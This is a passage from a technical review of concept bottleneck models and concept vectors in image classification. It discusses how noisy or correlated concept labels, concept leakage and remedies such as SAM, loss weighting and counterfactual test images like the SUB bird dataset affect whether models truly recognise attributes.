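Here $H(c)$ is the entropy of the concept's true labels, which measures how uncertain the label of a random image is. $H(c\mid\text{cluster})$ is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the image's cluster. The value of $h$ is 1 if every cluster contains only birds with blue upperparts or only birds without them, and 0 if every cluster has the same mixture as the whole dataset. The score averages $h$ over all concepts and over different numbers of clusters.

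On CUB, the score $h$ fell from 84.3% to 71.8% at 20% noise and 58.4% at 40%. On AwA2, it fell from 76.4% to 75.0% and 68.5% at the same noise levels. The drops are easier to interpret than the scores themselves, because splitting images into more clusters raises $h$ even for a useless representation. A score of 58.4% therefore doesn't mean the model has kept 58.4% of the concept.

### Which concepts take the loss

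Park and colleagues call a concept *susceptible* if its accuracy falls by more than the average drop across all 112 concepts. About 23% of the concepts qualified. At 40% noise, the model got 39.6% of the susceptible concepts right and 98.6% of the others.

Some concepts will have above-average loss whenever losses are uneven, so a susceptible set defined that way is to be expected. This set needs explaining because it is small, accounts for nearly all of the loss, and stays similar when the label flips are redrawn. The susceptible concepts may mostly be the attributes a species actually has. This explanation fits Park and colleagues' figures and is simpler than their suggestion that these concepts are more ambiguous.

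An accuracy of 39.6% on yes/no questions is worse than guessing. This makes sense if the noisy model answers "no" too often and the susceptible set is mostly attributes the species has, since the model would then be wrong about many of those and right about nearly everything the species lacks. Park and colleagues introduce the set by looking at a single species, where each attribute is either always present or always absent. The set's size also fits this reading, because 23% is about 26 attributes, and CUB's attributes come in 28 groups, such as wing colour, with typically one value per species in each. In 189 of the 200 species, the five attributes with the most weight were all in the susceptible set, which is unsurprising if both lists describe what the species looks like.

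If this is right, researchers should report accuracy separately for present and absent attributes, because a model with an overall concept accuracy of 85% can still miss most of the attributes present in an image.

### How far this carries over to real mistakes

The fall to 4.0% depends on how the model was trained. At 40% noise, the bird model's task accuracy was 6.1% with sequential training and 50.1% with joint training, but the joint model's concept accuracy fell to 57.3%. Someone who checked only task accuracy would prefer the joint model, although its explanations would be much worse.

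The joint model's concept accuracy was 85.9%, 78.4%, 67.6% and 57.3% at the four noise levels, always slightly below 100% minus the flip rate. A network that had memorised flipped labels and repeated them for similar birds would produce about this pattern. Flipped labels in the test set would also produce it, but then the independent model couldn't have scored above 60% at the highest noise level, as it did.

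Random flips are also an unusual kind of mistake. Let $q$ be the probability that an image shows the attribute, given everything visible in it. After random flips, the probability that its label is "yes" becomes

$$\gamma+(1-2\gamma)\,q$$

For any flip rate below 50%, this is above one half exactly when $q$ is, so with unlimited images random flips would not change any yes/no decision. They do harm because datasets are limited and networks memorise the wrong labels.

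Real labelling mistakes are lopsided and clustered, and more data doesn't remove them. Suppose annotators overlook 60% of necklaces and never invent one. If an image shows a necklace with probability $q$, its label is "yes" with probability $0.4q$. This never reaches one half, so a network that learns the labels perfectly will never report a necklace. Park and colleagues tried other patterns of mistakes, such as flipping labels within a group of attributes like wing colour, or only on images with a wrong class label. The results were similar, but none of these tests included mistakes that depended on what the image looked like or that turned "yes" into "no" more often than the reverse.

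Another weakness is that the "clean" CUB labels are majority votes, so every photograph of a species starts with the same labels. The flips come after the vote, and a second vote would remove most of them. With 30 images per species, the second vote would lose a correct attribute in about 1 in 4,000 cases at 20% noise and in 18% of cases at 40% noise. Researchers who vote over their own labels will face only the mistakes that voting leaves behind, not this kind of noise.

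The results for 10% and 20% noise are probably the most relevant, because annotators' labels for individual CUB photographs differ from the species' labels 16–18% of the time, and not all of those differences are mistakes.

Another of Park and colleagues' experiments shows that a CBM can classify well even when its concept labels are consistently wrong. They asked ChatGPT which of the CUB attributes each species has and trained a CBM on its answers, which agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time. (This probably counts only attributes marked as present, since two lists consisting mostly of "no" would agree far more often.) The model still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for a model trained on the human labels. Flipping 20% of the labels at random had lowered accuracy by 24 points. Labels that are wrong in the same way for every bird of a species can still distinguish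 the species, so the classifier works, but its explanations list attributes the birds don't have.

### What lopsided mistakes do to a concept vector

Park and colleagues studied only CBMs, but one can work out what wrong labels do to a CAV. A simple way to get one is to subtract the average activations of the counterexamples from the average activations of the examples. Let $\mu_1$ be the average for images that show the concept and $\mu_0$ the average for images that don't. If a share $w$ of the examples are wrong, with average $\mu_w$, and the counterexamples are all correct, the difference is

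$$(1-w)(\mu_1-\mu_0)+w(\mu_w-\mu_0)$$

If the wrong examples are a random sample of images without the concept, $\mu_w$ equals $\mu_0$ and the second term disappears. The difference gets shorter but keeps its direction. A CAV represents only direction, so random mistakes make it less stable but don't systematically change it.

Labeling mistakes change the CAV's direction when they fall mostly on one kind of image. The 43% of CelebA's "bald" faces that aren't bald may include many older men with thin hair. These faces would pull the vector towards whatever the men have in common, such as age. If the mislabeled faces pull as strongly per image as the bald ones, but in a perpendicular direction, the CAV ends up 37 degrees off. A class that responds to age could then get a high TCAV score for "bald". Testing the CAV on held-out pictures with the same labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because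 those pictures include the same kind of men.

A CAV needs few pictures, so an analyst can remove the mislabeled ones by hand without cleaning the whole dataset. Checking 125 examples at ten seconds each takes about 20 minutes. For an attribute like "no beard", where the mistakes are mostly among the "no" labels, the analyst needs to check the counterexamples too.

### Voting over a class

Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels. This works well against scattered mistakes, because if a worker misjudges one crow's wing, the workers who labelled the other crows outvote that worker.

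*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available hint of how much this helps. It reports a CBM trained on the original labels of single photographs, using all 312 attributes and the first 25 species. The model identified only 39.6% of the birds, although 25 species should be easier to tell apart than 200. With every concept replaced by its recorded value, it identified 70.6%. Both figures come from one training run on about 1,400 images, so they are a rough guide.

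Voting can lead to the loss of useful attributes. After the vote, Koh and colleagues kept only the attributes that at least ten species had, which left 112 of 312. This rule removes an attribute that belongs to only three species, even if every annotator labelled it correctly and it might be the best way to recognise those species.

Majority voting within a species also makes labels false for some images, so it suits statements about the species better than explanations of single photographs. Suppose the males of a species have black bellies and the females have brown ones, and 60% of the photographs show males. After the vote, every female is labelled "black belly". The original labels may have contained a few random errors, but the new ones are wrong for 40% of the photographs, all of them of females. An explanation for a female will then list a black belly when her belly is visibly brown.

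### Leaving out doubtful labels

Where an attribute really varies within a class, deleting doubtful labels may be better than overruling them by majority vote. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) compares missing and wrong labels by hiding some concept labels and corrupting others. On one dataset, ASIA, hiding 90% of the labels left task accuracy essentially unchanged and lowered concept accuracy by only 1.8 points. Overall, wrong labels did more harm than missing ones because they contradict the correct labels.

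The risk of a wrong label is another reason to mark a bird's hidden bill as "not visible" rather than guess. Wrong labels do the most harm when an attribute is rare. If only 50 images show it, mislabeling even a few of them removes a significant share of the "yes" labels.

Training probably introduces some wrong labels. Researchers usually crop training images at random to add variety, and a crop can cut off a tail while the label still describes its colour. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) that this creates wrong labels even in a perfectly annotated dataset. Cropping away less of each image seems an easy improvement for concepts tied to a small part of it.

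### Soft labels

A network trained on soft labels learns to output the annotator's probability, such as 0.7, so a doubtful label influences it less than a certain one. This helps only if the labels reflect how much doubt there is about each image. Annotators can supply such probabilities, but doing so takes longer, and the probabilities aren't always well calibrated. The soft labels that Collins and colleagues collected for CUB cover fewer than 200 birds, so they are more useful for testing a model than for training one.

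Label smoothing moves every label towards the middle by the same amount, for example from 1 to 0.9 and from 0 to 0.1. This discourages overconfidence but adds no information about which labels are doubtful, because a doubtful "yes" and an obvious one both become 0.9. In Park and colleagues' tests on CUB, task accuracy at 10% noise was 60.4% with smoothing and 57.7% with ordinary training. Smoothing did worse than ordinary training at 20% noise (46.8% against 50.3%) and at 30%, where its results also varied widely between runs.

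Concept scores that start out as continuous numbers may be more robust. *CI-CBM* (2026) describes a model that learns from scores for how well each concept fits an image. Adding random noise as strong as the scores lowered task accuracy only from 68.8% to 67.9% on one dataset and from 48.6% to 47.4% on another. Small errors in both directions average out more easily than flipped labels. As with the ChatGPT labels, good task accuracy doesn't show that the concepts kept their meaning.

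### Training that resists wrong labels

Park and colleagues' own remedy during training is *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM). Ordinary training looks for network weights $w$ with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\ \ell(w+\varepsilon)$$

At each step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and computes the gradient again there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them using this second gradient. The idea is that fitting a few wrong labels takes finely tuned weights, so a small change to the weights would undo the fit. For a simplified two-layer linear model, Park and colleagues show that SAM acts like a penalty on large activations and large final weights.

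| | CUB, 0% noise | CUB, 20% | CUB, 40% | AwA2, 0% noise | AwA2, 20% | AwA2, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.3% | 50.3% | 4.0% | 86.5% | 82.3% | 41.9% |
| SAM | 79.0% | 54.2% | 5.0% | 87.8% | 85.7% | 46.5% |

The gains from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) are small compared with the damage from wrong labels. On CUB, SAM added 4.7 points without any added noise, nearly as much as its largest gain (5.2 points, at 30% noise), so it may simply be a better way to train this network. It may also help with labels that the majority vote made false. SAM helped much more when the image network was a vision transformer, raising task accuracy at 20% noise from 31.1% to 47.3%. It needs two gradient computations per step, which roughly doubles the training time, and it has a hyperparameter, $\rho$, that someone has to choose.

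Park and colleagues say that SAM consistently beat both label smoothing and symmetric cross-entropy, another noise-resistant loss. Their results mostly support this, but at 30% noise, symmetric cross-entropy had slightly higher task accuracy (27.0% against 26.6%).

Penaloza and colleagues change the loss instead. Their method draws a random value for each concept from the model's predicted probabilities and compares it with the recorded label. The model learns from the label only when the two differ. They assume only that the recorded label is better than the model's draw, not that it's correct. In their experiments, their loss did better than the ordinary loss on three datasets, with and without added noise.

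Penaloza and colleagues' theoretical argument for why the method resists wrong labels is less convincing. If the model gives the recorded label a probability $\pi$, the ordinary loss pushes the model towards that label with strength $1-\pi$, and the new loss with an average strength of $(1-\pi)^2$. The new push is always weaker, which they present as caution. But for a wrong label to which the model rightly gives a probability of 0.1, the push only falls from 0.9 to 0.81, while for a correct label with $\pi=0.9$, it falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Labels that contradict the model's predictions therefore count for more relative to the rest. The method may well work, but probably for some other reason.

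### Correcting the most uncertain concepts first

If a person can check a few concepts for each image, it matters which ones. Park and colleagues rank them by the entropy of the predicted probability $\hat c$:

$$H(\hat c)=-\hat c\log\hat c-(1-\hat c)\log(1-\hat c)$$

This is highest when the predicted probability is 0.5 and close to zero when the probability is near 0 or 1. The user corrects the concepts at the top of the list. The table shows task accuracy on CUB.

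| | 0% noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 74.3% | 50.3% | 4.0% |
| Ten random concepts | 76.8% | 62.1% | 6.3% |
| Ten most uncertain concepts | 87.0% | 82.0% | 10.7% |
| Ten most uncertain concepts, with SAM | 90.9% | 85.1% | 12.4% |

At 20% noise, correcting concepts is the most effective remedy that Park and colleagues tested. Five corrections per image raised accuracy to 71.2%, close to the clean model's. At 40% noise, hardly anything helps, because *f* is too damaged to use correct concepts.

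They got even better results by correcting the five most susceptible concepts for each species, but that isn't a usable method. As they acknowledge, it requires a model trained on clean labels for comparison. It also requires knowing the species in advance, since each species has its own list.

Ranking concepts by uncertainty only reveals mistakes where the model's predictions are uncertain. Random label flips make predictions uncertain, so the method works well on them. But if annotators consistently label men with thin hair as bald, the model learns to do the same with high confidence, and these mistakes end up at the bottom of the ranking. Park and colleagues justify the ranking mathematically, but they assume that a concept's error grows in proportion to its uncertainty, which is false when the labels are consistently wrong.

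The person's own mistakes matter too, and which concepts they affect can matter more than how many there are. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with computer-drawn robots of two types, which differ in body parts such as head shape, feet and knees. Their CBM correctly classified 84.5% of the robots without help. They compared two sources of corrections, each right about 80% of the time. A simulated expert made mistakes equally often on every concept, while a language model that could see the pictures made most of its mistakes on the knees.

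With up to one correction per robot, the expert raised accuracy to 88.6%, and the language model lowered it to 83.9%. The images were too small for the CBM to detect knees, so it most often needed correction on that concept, and the language model only guessed at it. When the researchers swapped only the two sources' answers about knees, the results swapped too. Before relying on corrections, it's therefore worth measuring the corrector's accuracy on the concepts it will correct most often.

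### Writing the rule by hand

For some tasks, people already know how the concepts determine the class, so *f* doesn't have to learn it. Skirzyński and colleagues show this with pictures of completed Sudoku boards, which a model has to classify as valid or invalid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is true if that part contains every digit exactly once. A board is valid only if all 27 are true, so *f* can simply be their product:

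$$y=\prod_{j=1}^{27}c_j$$

In one experiment, up to 30% of the valid/invalid labels in the training data were flipped. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) with a hand-written rule was unaffected. With 30% of the labels flipped, a CBM that learned its rule lost about five percentage points, and an ordinary network lost about twenty.

The flipped labels here were class labels, while the concept labels stayed correct. A fixed rule protects *f* from both kinds of wrong label, but wrong concept labels still damage *g*. For the birds, experts could write a table of each species' attributes as the rule. In Park and colleagues' experiment, this should have repaired the fault that held the fully corrected model to 53.1%, but *g* would still have missed attributes.

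A strict rule can also make *g*'s mistakes matter more. On a valid Sudoku board, a single wrong concept changes the answer. When *g* got 97.5% of the concepts right, a quarter of the boards had at least one wrong concept. When the pictures were harder to read and *g* got 92.3% right, the share rose to 59%.

A more forgiving option is to compare the predicted concepts with a template for each class and choose the closest. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, use a yes/no template $p_j$ for each class $j$ and measure the distance

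$$d(\hat c,p_j)=\sum_k\lvert\hat c_k-p_{jk}\rvert$$

One wrong concept can change the distance to a template by at most 1, whereas its effect in a weighted sum depends on its weight. A reader can also see which concepts match the template poorly, and the model can leave an image unclassified if no template is close enough. Zhang and colleagues learn the templates from the predicted concepts, so wrong labels can still get into them, but an expert can read each template and spot wrong entries.

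Hand-written knowledge can also be wrong, and ordinary tests may not reveal the error. In the robot task, having knees counts slightly against one of the two types. Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a plausible but false constraint that knees could not count against that type, which set the weight for knees to zero. Accuracy on the training data fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. Before any corrections, the constrained model was more accurate on new robots than the unconstrained one, because it ignored a concept that *g* couldn't detect. But correcting every concept improved its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model. If a user told the constrained model that a robot had knees, its output would not change.

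## Testing whether a model confuses attributes that occur together

Suppose 1,000 bird photographs have correct labels for "blue crown" and "blue forehead", two attributes that nearly always occur together.

| | Blue forehead | No blue forehead |
|---|---|---|
| Blue crown | 95 | 5 |
| No blue crown | 5 | 895 |

A model might detect blue foreheads perfectly, ignore crowns, and give the same answer for both attributes. It would be right about the crown on 990 of the 1,000 photographs. A model that responds to the crown itself but is wrong on 2% of the photographs would be right on only 980, so its concept accuracy would be lower. The problem shows up only on the ten photographs that have just one of the attributes. The first model gets the crown wrong on all ten, while the second should get nearly all of them right.

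### Correlation in the labels, leakage in the model

*Concept correlation* is the tendency of two attributes to be present or absent together in a dataset. The usual measure is the phi coefficient:

$$\phi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{r_1r_0k_1k_0}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of images with both attributes, $n_{00}$ the number with neither, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers with only one. The denominator uses the row totals, $r_1$ and $r_0$, and the column totals, $k_1$ and $k_0$. Phi is 1 if the attributes always coincide, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if every image has exactly one of them. For the table above, it is 85,000/90,000, or 0.94.

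If each attribute appears in a share $p$ of the images, a model that copies one attribute's answer for the other has an accuracy of

$$1-2p(1-p)(1-\phi)$$

If two attributes each appear in half of the images and have a phi of 0.5, predicting one by copying the other gives 75% accuracy. If each appears in a tenth of the images, the same phi gives 91%. A moderate correlation is therefore enough to produce high concept accuracy when attributes are rare.

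*Leakage* means that a model's score for a concept contains information beyond the concept itself. It is a property of the model, whereas correlation is a property of the labels. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage between concepts, as when a crown score also depends on the forehead, from leakage of information about the class. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the same two categories.

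Parisini and colleagues illustrate leakage about the class with a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the model's concepts describes this, so training may encode it in the score for "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread.

CUB's class-level labels give every image of a species the same attributes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* points out that a model could therefore reach 100% concept accuracy just by recognising the species and looking up its attributes.

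Concept activation vectors (CAVs) for already trained classifiers can also confuse attributes that occur together. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary CAVs with vectors deliberately trained on features that accompany a concept but aren't part of it. It finds that ordinary CAVs often accurately separate images with the concept from images without it while relying heavily on such features.

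### Comparing images with one attribute and with both

*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) measured the correlations in CUB and in a set of 50,000 German traffic-sign photographs. CUB's highest correlations were between neighbouring parts of the same colour, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. In the traffic-sign set, only the stop sign has an octagonal shape or the word "stop", so the two always occur together and no photograph in the set can show which one a model uses.

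The simplest test takes each pair of attributes and splits the test images into those with both attributes or neither and those with exactly one. A model that recognises each attribute separately should do about equally well on both groups. On CUB, accuracy was lower on images with exactly one attribute when the two attributes had a strong positive correlation, and lower on images with both or neither when the correlation was strongly negative. Both results suggest the model used one attribute as evidence about the other.

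The test needs images that show one attribute without the other, and these can be scarce. In the traffic-sign data, only 18 of the 903 attribute pairs had enough variety to test. For attributes as common and as correlated as the blue crowns and foreheads above, 1% of images show just one of the two, so finding 100 such images means labelling about 10,000.

A second test removes the attribute from the picture and checks whether the model's "yes" changes to "no". When Heidemann and colleagues removed a bird's bill, their CUB model still predicted a black bill, among other bill attributes, with high confidence. (Whether a model uses the right region of the image is a question for a later section.)

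The two tests can give different results. For the digits "1" and "2" on speed-limit signs, whose correlation is 0.64, the model was about equally accurate on the two groups of images for "1". But removing the "1" from a sign barely changed either score, while removing the "2" changed both. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on combinations of features that a pairwise correlation doesn't capture.

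### Datasets with a correlation built in

To control the correlation, Heidemann and colleagues generated pictures that each contained two to four 3D shapes. The concepts were six shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus and icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). Size, colour and material varied at random. Each full dataset had 10,000 images, and a separate test set had no built-in correlation.

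They first varied the correlation between torus and icosphere from 0 to 1. Accuracy for the torus stayed high, but accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, it fell at lower correlations. One model, trained on half the data with a correlation of 0.89, seemed accurate on test images with the same correlation, but the split by attributes and the removal test showed that it hadn't learned the icosphere properly.

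They then made each of the 15 possible pairs of shapes coincide in every training image. The table gives four of the results on the uncorrelated test set.

| Shapes that always coincide | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 142.6 |
| Cube and cone | 45.1% | 99.8% | 144.9 |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | 144.5 |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% | 144.5 |

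Heidemann and colleagues conclude that the model learns either one of the two shapes or both to a limited extent. The accuracies suggest a simpler description, in which the model learns one answer and gives it for both shapes because they have the same label on every training image. On a test image with only one of the shapes, that answer must be right for one and wrong for the other. So whatever the model learns, the two accuracies can't add up to much more than 100% plus the share of test images with both shapes or neither. Their sum is between 142.6% and 146.2% for all 15 pairs, and that share was apparently about 44%, perhaps because an image with few shapes has less room for a second one.

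The correlation also lowered accuracy for other shapes. When the cube always appeared with the cone, the model failed to learn the cube, and its accuracy for the cylinder fell to 80.7% although the cylinder wasn't correlated with anything. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that cubes and cylinders share visual features that the model no longer learned. Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder's accuracy by 18.3 points but mostly didn't reduce the confusion between the correlated shapes.

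*Loss weighting* worked better for the correlated shapes. During training, it counts mistakes more heavily on images that show only one of the two.

| Shape tested, and its companion | Correlation | Ordinary training | With loss weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere, with torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Cube, with cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Icosphere, with torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
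| Cube, with cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

These gains required weights of 12 to 18. Heidemann and colleagues seem to have chosen the weights using results on the test set, so the gains may be a little too high. If the attributes always coincide, there are no images to give more weight to.

Wrong labels could be a bigger problem outside computer-drawn pictures. In the table of crowns and foreheads, randomly flipping 1% of the crown labels would make about ten more photographs appear to have only one attribute. Half of the photographs given the extra weight would then be mislabelled. It seems wise to check these images by hand before weighting them, and there are few enough to do so.

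### Measuring what a score gives away

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a concept score contains information about other concepts by using each score to predict the labels of all the concepts. It measures success by the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If the concepts are unrelated, a score that reflects only its own concept has an AUC near 1 for that concept and near 0.5 for the others.

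The test data had three unrelated yes/no concepts, and the class was "yes" if at least two of them were true. In a jointly trained concept bottleneck model (CBM), each concept's score predicted that concept with an AUC above 0.999. Each score also partly predicted the other two concepts, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, which measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed.

When one concept was left out of training, a concept bottleneck model's (CBM's) scores for the other two predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75. The CBM predicted the class with an AUC of 0.999, whereas a network using the true labels of those two concepts reached 0.875. The scores must therefore have carried information about the missing concept.

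The same problem can occur without joint training. In another experiment, a network was trained to recognise handwritten fours and fives using pictures that contained neither. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two scores. The true labels for four and five were "no" for every picture, so they couldn't reveal whether a digit was odd or even, and guessing would be 50% accurate. The second network reached 69% because the scores varied with how much each picture resembled a four or a five, which hinted at the digit it showed.

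Replacing scores with yes/no answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Mahinpei and colleagues also invented 100 meaningless concepts by dividing the pictures at random. Yes/no labels for these concepts predicted whether a digit was even with 78% accuracy, compared with 92% for scores. With enough concepts, even yes/no answers can together identify an image.

The purity test works only if the concepts are unrelated. In the table of crowns and foreheads, the true crown label predicts the forehead with an AUC of 0.97, so a perfect crown score would look very impure. Parisini and colleagues therefore subtract what the true labels already reveal. They use *mutual information*, $I(a,b)$, which is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces the entropy of $b$. Dividing it by the entropies of both gives a value between 0 and 1:

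$$N(a,b)=\frac{I(a,b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts $i$ and $j$ is

$$\text{ICL}_{ij}=\max\{0,\ N(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-N(c_i,c_j)\}$$

where $\hat c$ is a predicted score and $c$ a true label. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) does the same for a concept and the class $y$:

$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

A CTL above zero means the score contains more information about the class than the true concept label does. Averaging CTL over concepts, or ICL over pairs of concepts, gives one number per model.

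For the blue crowns and foreheads, the second term of the ICL is 0.84. If a model outputs the forehead's yes/no answer for both attributes, the first term is 1, so the ICL is only 0.16 even though the model ignores crowns entirely. Two unrelated attributes confused in the same way would have an ICL of 1. The maximum possible ICL is therefore lowest for the pairs most likely to be confused, and an average over all of CUB's 6,216 pairs would hide them. It seems better to compare each pair's ICL with the highest value its labels allow.

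Parisini and colleagues checked their leakage scores, CTL and ICL, against interventions. In one experiment with computer-drawn shapes, two CBMs had 100% concept accuracy and 100% task accuracy. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the first model's task accuracy stayed at 100% and the second's fell to about 33%. CTL and ICL correctly indicated more leakage in the second model.

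On CUB, CTL had a correlation of 0.72 with the loss of accuracy under interventions, and ICL had one of 0.67. The correlation for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, was 0.44. This measure also compares scores with true labels, but it trains a small network for each pair of concepts, so its values vary considerably from run to run. The results support the new measures, though Parisini and colleagues consider interventions an imperfect standard because a model can respond well to them and still leak.

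In the experiments, leakage also increased when training gave the concept labels little weight and when the concept set lacked information needed for the task. It tended to increase when *f* was too simple to compute the class from the concepts. A linear *f* has weights that are easy to read, but it may make the concept scores less trustworthy if the true rule isn't linear.

*Concept embedding models* (CEMs) allow even more leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced them in 2022 to improve task accuracy. A CEM computes two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. *f* receives the mixture, which can contain far more information than a yes or no. Parisini and colleagues report that removing up to 90% of the concepts on CUB left a CEM's task accuracy essentially unchanged, which would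 be hard to explain if the model relied on the concepts' meanings.

A low leakage score still doesn't show that a model recognises the attributes. If a model identifies the species and outputs its class-level labels, its predictions match the labels exactly, so both CTL and ICL are zero. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that a classifier given only the original image-level labels identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while widely used CBMs and CEMs exceed 70%. The gap hints at how much such species information matters, but part of it comes from mistakes in the image-level labels, so it isn't a clean measure of leakage.

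### Giving a Blue Jay a yellow crown

Changing one attribute and leaving the rest of the bird alone can separate the attribute from its species. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) does this with 38,400 generated pictures of 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced. In the paper's opening example, a CBM given a Blue Jay with a yellow crown outputs exactly the attributes it learned for ordinary Blue Jays, including the blue crown.

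The generator has a similar problem, in that it tends to draw a normal Blue Jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of the jay and one of any bird, both with a yellow crown. The generator removes noise step by step. In the early steps, the method averages the two noise predictions wherever they are similar, which makes the jay look more like the yellow-crowned bird. It gradually weakens this link so that the jay can regain its other features, and finally discards the second picture. For patterns and bill shapes, the second picture shows a particular species with the desired attribute, such as a Song Sparrow for a striped breast.

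Much of the work went into selecting species, attributes and pictures:

1. They kept the 33 species for which a bird classifier recognised all 20 trial pictures from the generator.
2. They kept the 45 attributes that a vision-language model could identify in real CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy.
3. For each of the 1,485 combinations, they generated 500 pictures. The vision-language model checked the new attribute, and they kept the 50 correct pictures with the highest confidence. Combinations with fewer than 50 correct pictures dropped out, leaving 831.
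4. Four volunteers checked 40 pictures per attribute. Bader and colleagues removed attributes that were right in less than 90% of these, as well as individual combinations that had gone wrong. This left 32 attributes and 768 combinations.

Bader and colleagues report two scores. The first is the percentage of pictures in which the model finds the new attribute, such as the yellow crown. The second is the percentage in which it does not find the old one, such as the blue crown. Neither score means much alone, because a model that always outputs "no" would score 0 on the first and 100 on the second, and one that always outputs "yes" would do the reverse. Their sum is more useful, since a model that answers at random gets about 100, however often it outputs "yes", while a perfect model gets 200.

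| Model | Training labels | New attribute found | Old attribute dropped | Sum | Accuracy on CUB photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | class-level, yes/no | 40.8% | 51.6% | 92.4 | 95.9% |
| Joint CBM | class-level, yes/no | 34.3% | 54.0% | 88.3 | 96.1% |
| One network per concept | class-level, yes/no | 0.4% | 100.0% | 100.4 | 78.3% |
| CEM | class-level, yes/no | 45.7% | 87.2% | 132.9 | 77.9% |
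| Independent CBM | class-level, soft | 12.9% | 94.0% | 106.9 | 84.8% |
| Joint CBM | class-level, soft | 5.8% | 94.0% | 99.8 | 85.8% |
| Independent CBM | image-level, yes/no | 32.8% | 73.6% | 106.4 | 81.6% |
| Joint CBM | image-level, yes/no | 27.1% | 67.1% | 94.2 | 83.4% |
| Independent CBM | image-level, soft | 11.2% | 91.6% | 102.8 | 80.9% |
| Joint CBM | image-level, soft | 6.1% | 92.4% | 98.5 | 74.9% |
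| People | – | 94.0% | 96.8% | 190.8 | 79.4% |

The soft labels reflect how certain CUB's annotators were. All the scores for new attributes, and those in the last column, cover only the 17 new attributes that are also among the CBMs' usual 112.

The standard independent CBM reported the new attribute in 40.8% of the pictures and the old one, which was no longer there, in 48.4%. Yet its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 95.9%. This is strong evidence that high concept accuracy on CUB doesn't show that a model recognises attributes.

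The CBM doesn't seem to always predict the original species' attributes, because both scores would then be close to zero, as in the Blue Jay example. Bader and colleagues suggest that CBMs predict the attributes of the most similar species they were trained on, which could sometimes be a different species that has the new attribute. The CBM may also recognise some attributes directly. The two scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

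When trained on image-level labels, the independent CBM reported the old attribute in only 26.4% of the pictures, down from 48.4%, probably because these labels reward a model less for relying on the species. But it also detected the new attribute less often. Image-level labels seem to weaken the link to the species without teaching the model to detect the attribute, perhaps because so many of the labels are wrong.

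Among the CBMs, those trained on soft labels scored lowest on new attributes. This may be partly because a model trained on uncertain labels learns to output lower probabilities, so fewer of them pass the cutoff for "yes". An AUC for each attribute would show whether these models still give higher probabilities to birds that have the attribute.

Two of the other results should be read with caution. The separate networks, a remedy that Heidemann and colleagues had tried on shapes, output "no" almost every time, so the networks' 78.3% on CUB photographs is roughly what a model gets without recognising anything. This training run probably failed, so it isn't much evidence against the remedy. The CEM did best on SUB, but its 77.9% on ordinary photographs was no better than the separate networks' score. This is odd, and it leaves some doubt about how far ahead CEMs are.

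### Vision-language models on the same pictures

Bader and colleagues also tested six vision-language models. These can't easily answer yes or no, so each had to choose the best-fitting attribute from a group, such as all the crown colours, or "none". A random choice would pick the new attribute 9.3% of the time and avoid the old one 90.7% of the time.

The best model, EVA-CLIP, found the new attribute in 46.8% of the pictures, and the weakest found it in 39.2%. The models chose the old attribute in 18% to 27% of cases, two to three times as often as chance. People scored 92.4% and 97.3% on this version of the task. The vision-language models use visual evidence for the new attribute, since they choose it about twice as often as the old one, but what they learned in training about the species still seems to influence the answer. Their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the CBMs,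 which make a separate prediction for each attribute.

### Objections to SUB

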